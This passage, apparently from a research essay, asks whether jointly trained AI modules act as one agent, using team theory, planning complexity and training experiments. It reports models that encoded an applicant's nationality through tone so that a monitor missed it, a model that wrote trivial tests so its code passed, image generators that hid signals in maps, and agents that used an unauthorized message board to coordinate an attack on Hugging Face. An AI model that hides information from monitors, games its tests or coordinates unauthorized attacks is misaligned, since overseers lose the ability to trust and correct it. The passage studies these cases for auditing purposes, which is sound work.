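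Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions. Their conclusion does little to weaken the level-of-description view, because its defenders need only claim that some descriptions fit better than others.

An intervention can separate two descriptions that fit the same behaviour. In an experiment reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model moved through a grid towards a goal square. In one version, it had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked the way, and it succeeded in every run. Its goal could have been only to reach the square, or to collect the key as well. When the researchers removed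 the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The first description fits better, but neither fits exactly, because a model whose only goal was the square would have had no reason to approach the key, and one that always had the key as a goal would have collected it much more often.

Arghal and colleagues nevertheless think that behaviour alone can't establish a system's goals. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or behave well because doing so serves some other goal, so they also examined the model's internal activity. Their experiment involved a single agent, so it doesn't show how to divide a composite system into agents, but it does support testing descriptions in circumstances where they lead to different predictions.

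### Whether the count is arbitrary

Drexler's example of a system that values all outcomes equally is a problem for this view. If having a constant utility function is enough to make something an agent, then the retriever, the writer, the pair and each document in the collection all qualify, and we can count as many agents as we like.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept that anything is an agent under a constant utility, but reply that this description is never wrong only because it predicts nothing informative. Their definition of a non-trivial agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because it requires only that the policy change in some circumstances. A retriever whose picks changed haphazardly whenever users' tastes changed would still qualify, because a constant utility permits any change.

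The comparison with a baseline in the voting simulation provides a stronger condition. We can require the utility we attribute to a system to predict its responses to new interventions better than a description without that utility. A constant utility fails this condition because it gives no reason to expect one response over another. The condition therefore rules out agents that exist only because we chose an empty goal for them.

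More than one description can still pass the abstraction test, as in the actor-critic case, where the two descriptions are compatible and suit different interventions. The chess program and the spam filter are a harder case. A description of them as one agent that maximizes the sum of their scores would remain accurate if someone changed the rules of chess or the definition of spam, so it passes the abstraction test, just as the two programs passed the gradient test.

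A defender can reply that the merged description is no simpler than the separate ones and predicts nothing new. Leaving out the critic, by contrast, gives a simpler model and shows a pursuit of reward that is in neither part's utility. This seems a fair reason to accept one merger and reject the other, but it adds simplicity to the criterion, and there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against detail. The simpler model also has practical advantages for some purposes. Jørgensen and colleagues mention cases in which researchers can't run new experiments on the detailed system, or in which calculating its equilibria would take too much computation.

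The number of agents in the retriever and the writer then depends on which changes the auditor needs to predict. A one-agent description may be enough to predict how the answers will change if the developer retrains the pair for users with different tastes. It would not be enough to predict the effect of replacing the writer or using the retriever in a legal search tool, because a model that combines the two modules into one decision cannot represent a change to only one of them.

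A developer could also misuse this flexibility by giving an auditor only the two-agent description of an actor-critic system and truthfully reporting that neither agent, taken alone, has an incentive to influence the world. The auditor can guard against this by listing the interventions that matter before seeing the developer's description, then asking for a model that covers all of them.

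## When decision-makers with a common reward differ from a single one

Economists and control theorists call several decision-makers a "team" when they have the same objective but different information or different actions. *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) reviews the early mathematics of such teams, in which each agent has partial information and partial control. If a common reward gives the retriever and the writer the same objective, they are a team in this sense, and team theory can show when they act as a single decision-maker would.

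### A better outcome that neither can reach alone

Suppose the retriever can fetch either full reports (A) or short summaries (B), and the writer has to develop a way of writing that suits one or the other. The payoff is common to both modules:

| | Writer suited to reports (A) | Writer suited to summaries (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever fetches reports (A) | 10 | 0 |
| Retriever fetches summaries (B) | 0 | 5 |

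If both modules choose B, neither can gain by switching to A alone, because that would cut the shared payoff from 5 to 0. The pair can therefore stay at B even though the payoff would be 10 if both chose A. A single decision-maker choosing for both modules would compare all four combinations and pick A for each.

Control theorists call an outcome like B "person-by-person optimal". *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes a common way to find one. A planner guesses a strategy for every member, improves one member's strategy while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for each member until changing any one member's strategy no longer helps. The result is not, in general, the best the team could do.

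In 1962, the economist Roy Radner proved that in one-shot team problems with a smooth, strictly convex (bowl-shaped) cost, the only person-by-person optimum, where no member can do better by changing its strategy alone, is the best joint strategy. Suppose the retriever supplies x facts, the writer adds y more, and the cost is (x + y − 10)² + x² + y². Each module's best choice is half the difference between 10 and the other's choice. If they take turns choosing, starting from x = 0, they pick y = 5, x = 2.5, y = 3.75, x = 3.125, and so on. Both approach 10/3, which a single decision-maker would also choose. Neural networks don't generally have convex losses, so Radner's result doesn't guarantee that jointly trained modules will reach the best joint strategy.

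The payoff table may seem to prove that the modules are two decision-makers, but a single learner would follow the same gradient and could get stuck at B as well. Let p be the probability that the retriever chooses A, and q the probability that the writer does. The expected payoff is

J = 10pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q)

and its slopes are 15q − 5 for p and 15p − 5 for q. If both probabilities start at 0.3, both slopes are −0.5, so gradient ascent lowers p and q until the pair always chooses B.

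A different single learner, which keeps a score for each of the four pairs of choices and turns the scores into probabilities, would not stay stuck at B. As long as its average payoff is below 10, gradient ascent keeps raising the score of the pair that earns 10, so the learner eventually settles on A, though it may stay near B for a while first. The two single learners differ only in what they can change independently. Getting stuck at B is therefore evidence about how a system searches, but only weak evidence about how many optimizers it contains.

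### Information that one module has and the other lacks

Better search can't remove a gap caused by missing information. Suppose half the users are beginners and half are experts. The writer can tell which from the conversation, but the retriever sees only the latest question, which is the same for both groups. An answer succeeds only if the documents suit the user and the writer explains them at the right level. Whatever the retriever does, its documents suit half the users on average, so the pair succeeds at most 50% of the time. A single decision-maker that had read the conversation before choosing the documents could succeed every time.

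A single decision-maker with only the latest question would also be limited to 50%, so missing information alone doesn't show that there are two decision-makers. In the pair, however, the other component already has the missing fact when the retriever chooses, but the retriever doesn't.

Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) is mainly about how best to gather information and distribute it among team members with common interests. In the example, showing the conversation to the retriever raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, and the developer can weigh that gain against the extra processing a longer input requires. A single decision-maker who remembers everything and uses it in every choice still has to decide what information to gather, but not how to distribute it.

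### Why planning for a team is harder

Many problems involve a sequence of decisions rather than one round. The standard model for a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step:

- The world is in one of a finite number of states, which the agents may not see.
- Each agent chooses an action using only its own history of observations.
- The actions and chance together determine the next state, the common reward and each agent's next observation.

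*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that with one agent, the model is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If that agent also sees the state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared how hard it is to plan in these models. They asked whether any policy can reach a given expected total reward within a fixed number of steps that is smaller than the number of states.

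| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent that sees only part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents whose observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents whose observations may not reveal it even together | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE puts the same kind of limit on memory instead of time. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no fast method can solve every team problem. They have not proved that P and PSPACE differ, although most expect that they do.

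The third row shows most clearly how a team differs from a single agent. Together, the team's members have enough information to determine the state. Planning would be in the table's easiest class if one agent had all of that information, but it is in the hardest class when the information is split between two agents.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which specifies the size of a grid and which types of tile may sit next to each other. The grid can be very large, since 20 binary digits are enough to specify one about a million squares wide. In outline, each agent is told one location and has to name a tile for it, without knowing the other agent's location. If the locations are the same, the tiles must be the same type, and if the locations are adjacent, the tiles must be allowed next to each other. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only by following a single tiling that works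 across the whole grid. One agent that saw both locations would need only two tiles that met these conditions.

A lone agent can also summarize everything it has observed as a probability for each state of the world and plan from that summary. A team member needs more than this, because it has to predict the other members' actions, which depend on observations it hasn't seen. Nayyar and colleagues add that members with different information can't be expected to hold consistent beliefs.

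The complexity of a problem does not measure how many decision-makers it involves. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found classes of team problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, including some in which the agents' observations and effects on the world are independent. For example, if a chess program and a spam filter are rewarded for the sum of their scores, a planner can solve each problem separately, yet the two programs are clearly two decision-makers. But even one-shot team problems can be hard. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general case is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

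The results also concern the difficulty of finding the best policy in the worst case, whereas developers usually settle for a good policy on the tasks they have. Bernstein and colleagues point out that approximate methods such as gradient descent can guarantee a local optimum at best. The complexity results therefore support only the conclusion that we can't, in general, replace a team with a single agent that has the team's pooled information and expect the problem to stay the same.

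### Sufficient recall

Sufficient recall is the condition that Kenton and colleagues suggest might stop their grouping algorithm from merging agents that share a utility.

Checking for sufficient recall involves drawing an arrow from one decision rule to another whenever the best version of the second can depend on the first. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own decision rules never form a loop. Each arrow can be tested. For example, there is an arrow from the retriever to the writer if changing the retriever's rule could still change the expected rating when the writer's inputs and answer are held fixed.

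Suppose first that the writer sees the documents and the whole conversation, including the question the retriever received. Once we know all this and the answer, learning how the retriever chooses documents doesn't help us predict the rating, so there is no arrow from the retriever to the writer. There is an arrow from the writer to the retriever, because the best documents to fetch depend on what the writer will do with them. One arrow can't make a loop, so the pair has sufficient recall and may count as one agent.

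Suppose the retriever can also see the user's past searches, but the writer can't. If the retriever fetches introductory documents for users who have searched like beginners, those documents are a clue to the user's level. How the writer should interpret the clue depends on the retriever's rule, and the retriever's best rule still depends on the writer's. The arrows form a loop, so the pair would count as two agents under the condition.

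The condition gives sensible answers in several harder cases:

- In the payoff table, neither module sees the other's choice before making its own, so each rule depends on the other and there is a loop. If the writer could see which kind of document had arrived and adapt to it, its best rule would be to match, whatever the retriever's rule was. The retriever would then do best to choose A.
- In an assistance game, the robot has to interpret the human's actions as clues to her preferences, and the human's best actions depend on how the robot will interpret them. The loop separates the human from the robot.
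- Two delivery robots that can't communicate also form a loop if the model has one variable for total parcels. If it has a separate count for each robot, the grouping algorithm already finds two agents.

Sufficient recall does less well with the beginners and experts. The writer sees everything the retriever saw, so there is no loop and the pair counts as one agent, even though half of its answers fail because the retriever lacks a fact that the writer has. Sufficient recall checks whether later decisions are made with the information behind earlier ones, but not whether an earlier decision could have used information already elsewhere in the system.

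The condition also conflicts with how people ordinarily count agents. A person who leaves herself a note in the morning and has forgotten by evening what prompted it can fail the condition, but she is still one person. A manager and her assistant can pass it if they want the same thing and she has seen everything he saw and knows what he chose, yet most people would still count them as two. The condition identifies a real feature of how decisions fit together, which is useful to an auditor, but determining how many agents there are requires another criterion as well.

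### A coordinator who issues rules

The best formal case for treating a team as one decision-maker comes from Nayyar and colleagues. In their model, each member has a private memory and all members can read a shared one. An imagined coordinator, who sees only the shared memory, sends each member a rule that gives an action for each possible state of that member's private memory. The members apply these rules mechanically. The coordinator sends rules rather than actions because the right action may depend on private information.

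In the example with past searches, the latest question is the shared information. The coordinator can tell the retriever to fetch introductory documents for users who have searched like beginners, and tell the writer to treat those documents as a sign that the user is a beginner. The two rules fit each other because one decision-maker chose both, so the loop between them is no longer an obstacle. In the payoff table, the coordinator would choose A for both.

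Nayyar and colleagues prove that the team can follow exactly the strategies the coordinator can prescribe, with the same expected cost. They also show that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP, so single-agent planning methods apply to it.

The method can reduce the number of combinations a planner has to evaluate. Suppose each of two members sees two yes-or-no facts, one shared and one private, and then chooses between two actions. Each member can face four situations, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and a planner who checks every combination has to evaluate 256. The coordinator already knows the shared fact, so for each value of that fact, each member needs only a rule for responding to its private fact. There are four such rules per member, which makes 16 pairs for each value, or 32 in all.

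This does not contradict the complexity results, because the coordinator is a single agent with an enormous number of options. Each option is a rule that assigns an action to every situation a member can be in. If a member's private memory holds ten yes-or-no observations, the member can be in 1,024 situations, and with two actions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for that member, or about 10³⁰⁸.

The method also needs particular conditions. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) presents it as a way to solve a subclass of decentralized problems. In the model that Nayyar and colleagues use:

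- The shared memory only grows. If it lost some of its contents, the coordinator could no longer update its beliefs correctly and the main results would fail.
- Fixed protocols determine what each member shares and what it keeps.
- What a member keeps in its private memory can't depend on the shared memory.
- The planner knows the probabilities and costs.

A chatbot could easily break the first condition. If a conversation is so long that the modules have to drop its opening, they lose information they once shared.

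### Whether equivalence in planning is identity

Even when the conditions hold, the team may not be one decision-maker, because the translation covers every strategy, good or bad. If the retriever and the writer are stuck at B, a matching coordinator prescribes B. The chess program and the spam filter also have a matching coordinator once we add up their scores, so this test is as easy to pass as the gradient test was.

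The coordinator also differs from what we might expect "the whole system" to be, because it knows only what every member knows, not everything the members know between them. In the example with beginners and experts, it would see the latest question but not the conversation. It could tell the writer how to treat each kind of user, but it would have to give the retriever a rule based on the question alone, so it would succeed only 50% of the time. A single decision-maker would need the members' pooled information to succeed every time, and the theorem doesn't provide such a decision-maker.

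This gap disappears if all the members have identical information. The coordinator's rules then become plain actions, and Nayyar and colleagues show that the problem is the same as one in which a single controller chooses every action. A retriever and a writer that always received the same inputs would come closest to this. But if a developer replaced the writer, even this pair would differ from a coordinator that made a new plan, because the frozen retriever would keep its old rule.

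Nayyar and colleagues call their coordinator "fictitious", which seems right for a finished system in which nothing chooses the members' rules jointly. It would be less fictitious if each member worked out what the coordinator would prescribe and followed its own part. The members could do this because they can all read the shared memory, as long as they all resolved ties in the same way. Whether trained modules do anything like this depends on their internal workings, and can't be inferred from the equivalence of the two planning problems.

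### Central training and separate use

During training, something closer to a real coordinator may exist. In centralized training with decentralized execution, a common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the training algorithm can use information from every agent, but each trained agent must act on its own inputs. Often a central critic that sees all the agents' observations and actions guides the updates to each agent's policy, and developers discard it after training. The approach suits problems like robotic soccer, which Bernstein and colleagues give as an example of planning for agents whose communication will be limited during play.

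A developer could train the retriever and the writer this way, with a critic that reads the whole conversation, the documents and the answer. Even if the critic learned all four payoffs in the table exactly, the modules might not end up at A. If the algorithm uses the critic only to estimate how each module's choices affect the expected payoff under the other's current policy, the slopes are still 15q − 5 and 15p − 5. From 0.3, the modules still move to B, although accurate predictions make their updates less noisy. An algorithm that chose centrally, by using the critic to find the best pair of choices and then training each module to make its half, would reach A.

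The count may therefore change when training ends. Suppose 60% of the people who ask a certain question during training are beginners. The critic can see which ones are, but the retriever must act without knowing. The retriever therefore learns to fetch introductory documents, and the pair succeeds 60% of the time. After release, only 30% of the users are beginners. The writer can tell from the conversations that most users are now experts, but it can't make the retriever fetch advanced documents, so the success rate falls to 30%. Retraining on the new users would raise it to 70%.

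The training process is arguably one optimizer here, because it pools the information and adjusts both modules for the same reward. The released pair looks more like a team. Its members may still work well together because one process trained them, whereas modules from different runs may have learned incompatible habits. If the developer lets the writer send the retriever a summary of the conversation before the retriever picks documents, the pair could succeed every time and would behave much more like a single decision-maker, without any change to the reward. To judge how far the modules can act as one, an auditor therefore needs to know what each can see in use, as well as how the developer trained them.

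## Whether a shared reward produces strategies that span modules

If joint training makes the retriever and the writer act as one optimizer, the retriever should learn to do things that increase the shared reward only because of what the writer does next. For example, it might put a particular document first whenever the user seems impatient, while the writer learns to give a short answer when that document comes first, though neither behavior would be much use alone.

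The closest thing to a controlled test comes from research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls a hack "multi-step" if at least two of its steps are each necessary for the reward but not sufficient alone. A strategy that spans modules has the same structure, except that different modules take the steps.

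### Two steps and one outcome

Farquhar and colleagues trained language models on tasks with two steps, each of which earns a reward. Call the rewards r₁ and r₂. The two training methods they compared differ in what the first step learns from:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step to maximise r₁ + r₂.
- Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains the first step to maximise r₁ alone.

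The second step maximises r₂ under both methods. In MONA, r₁ can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the first step will be later, as long as the overseer does not base that judgement on what actually happens. Both methods used the same rewards in these experiments, so the comparison isolates the effect of training the first step on r₂ as well.

In one task, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A second language model monitors the summaries and penalizes references to nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can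 reach 1.

Over five runs of each method, models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and ordinarily trained models scored well above that. The monitor penalized almost nothing in either group. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained models' scores fell sharply, but the MONA models' scores did not. The ordinarily trained models had learned to convey nationality through tone. One wrote approvingly of a Welsh applicant's finances, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it stressed how little money she had left after expenses.

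In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it only through tone. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not be the reason it hid nationality.

In a second task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that has to pass them. The first reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. Models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on the researchers' more thorough tests.

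Both results fit the shared-loss view, which predicts that an early step will come to serve a later reward once training gives the step credit for that reward. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model searched internally for a code or a loophole.

A step can stand in for a module because the summary feeds into the decision much as the retriever's documents feed into the writer. Giving the summary credit for the decision is like training the retriever on users' ratings, while judging the summary alone is like training it on relevance labels.

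The analogy fails in an important respect because one model performs both steps with the same parameters. An update that changes how the model writes about English applicants may also change how it reads such writing, so the model may learn a code more easily than two separate networks would. MONA doesn't fully separate the training either, since both rewards still adjust the same parameters.

Farquhar and colleagues also examined whether the loan strategy depended on both steps. They gave the summaries to a frozen model that had not trained on the task and measured how much the reward fell. This is a form of cross-play, which means testing a module or agent with partners it was not trained with. Early in ordinary training, the reward fell only slightly, so the summaries were exploiting how a model without this training already reacts to tone. By the end of training, it fell by about half,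 which suggests that the two steps had adapted to each other. But the reward also fell by about half for the MONA models, which were not conveying nationality. Their neutral summaries left more of the work to the second step, and the frozen model had not learned to do it. An auditor therefore needs to know what the original partner had learned to interpret a large drop in cross-play.

### How the final outcome gets back in

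Withholding the final reward from an early step removes the incentive only if the reward cannot reach that step another way, such as through an overseer who judges the step by its results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of MONA in which a frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the summary's immediate reward. The summaries began to convey nationality again because training could still adapt them to the frozen model, even though that model could not change.

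Another route is selection outside the training loss. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave a learner a repeated choice between cooperating and defecting, with a reward that depended on its present move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

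Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Learners trained to maximise only the current round's reward almost always learned to defect, as intended.

They then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learning algorithm. It trains many learners at once and, in an outer loop, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though each learner's own updates were still based only on the present reward. The outer loop favored learners whose earlier moves had left them in a good position. This happened even when it compared learners on a single round, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is benefiting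 from it.

The same correlation led a supposedly short-sighted learner to cooperate even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each move, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. It rarely switched moves, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most cases, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests more.

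Suppose a developer trains ten retriever-writer pairs with a separate loss for each module, keeps the pair with the best user ratings, and starts the next round from copies of it. Neither loss includes the ratings, but the developer still uses them to select parameters for both modules. Choosing one pair in ten provides only about 3.3 bits of selection, so a single round is unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy, but many rounds might. An auditor counting base optimizers therefore needs to know how the developer chose the released system as well as what losses trained it. Krueger and colleagues studied one learner at successive times, so their experiments don't establish how strongly such selection would act on two modules.

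### Signals between two image generators

An older experiment did involve modules with separate parameters. CycleGAN contains one generator that turns aerial photographs into maps and another that turns maps into aerial photographs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the pair on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Write F for the photo-to-map generator and G for the map-to-photo generator. Both learn from a consistency loss,

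‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

which is low when a photograph x or a map y survives the round trip. Two discriminators also push the generators towards realistic images. As in other GANs, this means that the whole system does not descend one loss, even though the two generators share the consistency loss.

When the generators turned a photograph into a map and back, they recovered details that maps normally leave out, such as the colour of a roof. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The corresponding area of the generated map looked solid grey, yet the second generator reproduced the dots precisely. When the researchers increased the contrast of the maps, they found faint, fine-grained variations in areas that had looked plain.

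The researchers tested how the reconstructed photographs depended on these variations by adding noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the photograph substantially, and stronger noise changed it only slightly more. Smoother noise had much less effect, so most of the information was in the fine variations rather than in the visible map. In another test, the researchers edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second generator produced both trees.

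The pair had therefore acquired a strategy that neither generator could carry out alone, and both may have adapted to it. Chu and colleagues searched for small changes to a map that would make the second generator produce a photograph they had chosen, and smaller changes were enough as training went on. The second generator was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while the first was learning to send them.

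The experiment didn't include separately trained generators for comparison, so it can't show how much of the strategy required joint training. The loan experiment suggests that the first generator might have learned to send signals to a frozen partner too. Passing the maps to a generator from another training run would show whether the code was specific to the pair.

CycleGAN is an awkward case for counting optimizers by internal search. Each generator converts one image into another, with no apparent comparison of alternatives, so the natural count is zero. Yet the two generators together carried out a strategy that an auditor inspecting the maps by eye would miss. Strategies that span modules are therefore poor evidence that anything inside the system is searching, because gradient descent may have found them.

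The case also makes Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile less reassuring, because the generators had nothing to negotiate. Their code was fragile in another sense, since ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction. An auditor could run a similar test on the retriever and the writer by shuffling or paraphrasing the documents. If changes that preserve the meaning sharply lower the ratings, the documents may be carrying a signal that a reader would not notice, though the writer might also just be sensitive to order and wording.

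### When one agent stops contributing

A common reward can also leave one agent doing nearly all the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, in which two agents take turns on mathematics problems. A planner breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a solver does the calculations. Training compares several attempts at the same problem and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right.

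The researchers measured how much each message influenced the next by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how the probabilities of the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The solver often left its turn blank, or summarized or copied what the planner had written.

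Performance was lower when the solver was idle. The table gives the average percentage solved across seven sets of mathematics problems, for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and solver, prompts only | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Planner and solver, trained on the final answer (ReMA) | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, trained on the final answer | 55.08 | 58.05 |
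| Planner and solver, trained with additional rewards | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Part of the cause was that the loss averages over the number of turns in each attempt. Suppose two successful attempts earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn in the shorter attempt then carries three times as much weight, other things being equal. Early in training, attempts with an idle solver tended to be shorter, so training reinforced them more strongly. Zhang and colleagues argue that short attempts also have an advantage when they fail, but this doesn't seem to follow, because dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty for a short failure larger.

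Removing the averaging only partly solved the problem. The researchers also rewarded messages for influencing what came next, and rewarded the solver for discarding its earlier work when this made a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With all three changes, the two agents solved more problems than the single agent. On one competition set, the 7-billion-parameter system scored 62.5% with all three changes, 55% with the averaging kept, and 52.5% without the reward for influence. The best results therefore came from agents that did not learn from the shared reward alone.

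Zhang and colleagues describe the idle solver as a collapse into an ineffective single agent. "Single" here means that only one agent contributes. On the shared-loss view, the planner and the solver were one optimizer from the start. They were also one module throughout, because both roles used the same parameters. The number of contributing agents can therefore change while the number of losses and modules stays the same. If the retriever always returned the same ten documents and the writer answered from memory, users' ratings would still have trained both, but the two would have no joint strategy.

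The experiment covers one training method and one kind of task, so it doesn't show that common rewards usually make agents idle. But the underlying difficulty is general, because a single score for the result contains little information about how much each agent contributed. In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) blame the same problem for language-model agents' trouble learning to coordinate. They assign each agent separate credit, expressed in ordinary language, and report that agents then learn cooperative tasks from fewer attempts.

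### Training one agent around frozen ones

Some developers avoid the problem of dividing credit by training only one agent. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and gives them to subagents that work in parallel. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, according to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and the training objective leaves out the subagents' actions. The subagents run on frozen, earlier versions of the model, so they share much of its training history.

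According to Kimi, the swarm can include up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other public industrial system whose developer explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It also notes that outsiders can't reproduce the training from the published details.

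The orchestrator can also leave its subagents idle. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it goes back to doing tasks one after another even when it could use subagents in parallel. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, calls this "serial collapse" and tries to prevent it by rewarding parallel work early in training. As with ReMA, the developers had to reward the division of labour directly because rewarding the final outcome did not reliably produce it.

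This is not joint training, because the subagents are frozen. They can't learn to interpret the orchestrator's instructions in a special way, but the orchestrator can still learn which instructions get useful work out of them. Any strategy that spans the swarm must therefore rely on the subagents' existing behavior. The training run has one base optimizer and adjusts one module, so it doesn't test whether joint training merges several modules into one optimizer. Moonshot's choice to freeze the subagents does suggest that training a whole swarm together is currently difficult.

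Developers use the same arrangement for retrieval. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of ways to adapt AI agents and their tools, describes search agents that learn from a frozen writer. In QAgent, one such system, the search agent gets a reward of 1 if the writer answers correctly from the documents the agent retrieved, and 0 otherwise. According to the survey, this forces the agent to optimize for the quality of what it retrieves.

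The loan experiment gives a reason for doubt. It also judged the first step by the result from a frozen decision-maker, and the first step learned to exploit how that model reacted to tone. Freezing the writer prevents it and the search agent from developing a code together, but the search agent can still adapt to the writer. It could learn to find documents that lead that particular writer to the right answer, even if they would not help anyone else. Testing the search agent with several different writers would help to distinguish this strategy from good retrieval.

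### Coordination without a joint loss

Agents may be able to coordinate without a joint loss. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents took part, all in separate sandboxes, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). OpenAI was testing the models at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but their earlier training may have rewarded them for working together.

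If joint training did not produce the cooperation, then similar agents with similar tasks needed only a way to communicate in order to cooperate. An auditor who finds modules cooperating therefore can't conclude that they were trained jointly. Even a developer who has kept the modules' losses separate still has to check what channels connect them.

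## What one loss leaves open about each module's objective

When a developer computes the loss from the final output alone, every way of dividing the work among the modules that gives the same output gets the same loss. Joint training can therefore determine what a composite system does without determining what each module contributes. Two modules with one adjustable number each are enough to show this.

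### Errors that cancel

Suppose a system receives a number x and should return it unchanged. Module one adds b₁ and module two subtracts b₂, so the output is x + b₁ − b₂ and the squared error is

L = (b₁ − b₂)²

The loss is zero whenever b₁ and b₂ are equal, whether both are 0, 3 or a million. Module one then outputs x + b₁, and module two subtracts the same amount. An auditor who saw only the system's final outputs couldn't tell which value training had reached.

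Under gradient descent, the starting values of b₁ and b₂, which developers usually draw at random, determine b. The slopes are 2(b₁ − b₂) for b₁ and −2(b₁ − b₂) for b₂, so each step moves the two numbers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and their sum never changes. If they start at 4 and 2, both end at 3, and if they start at 1 and −1, both end at 0.

The value of b matters once someone combines modules from different systems. If module two from the run where b ended at 3 is paired with a module one whose b is 0, the output is x − 3 and the squared error is 9, even though each module came from a system that made no errors.

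Repairs can backfire in the same way. A developer who noticed that module one was off by 3 and corrected it would raise the error from 0 to 9 until module two had retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes a worse case. A better upstream model can leave the downstream model with a harder problem, and if the downstream model is too simple to solve it or has too few examples to learn from, it performs worse than before, even after retraining.

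Adding even a small multiple of b₁² + b₂² to the loss would determine b, because 0 would then be the only best value for both b₁ and b₂. A separate loss on module one's output would also work. Developers need such measures only if the jobs of real modules can drift as freely as b can.

### Modules that don't do their named jobs

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this on neural module networks, which answer a question by running a short program made of trained modules. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against two photographs, for example, a "find" module marks the dogs, a "filter" module keeps the black ones, a "count" module counts each group, and a final step compares the two numbers. In the basic version, training used only the correct true-or-false answer.

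For 536 examples, experts marked what each module should have picked out. The researchers scored the modules' choices against these marks using F1, which is high only if a module picks most of the right items and few wrong ones. Because the modules could choose only from regions that another program had proposed, the highest possible score was 0.89.

| System | Correct answers | Faithfulness of modules (F1) |
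|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a restricted counter, direct training and limited word context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

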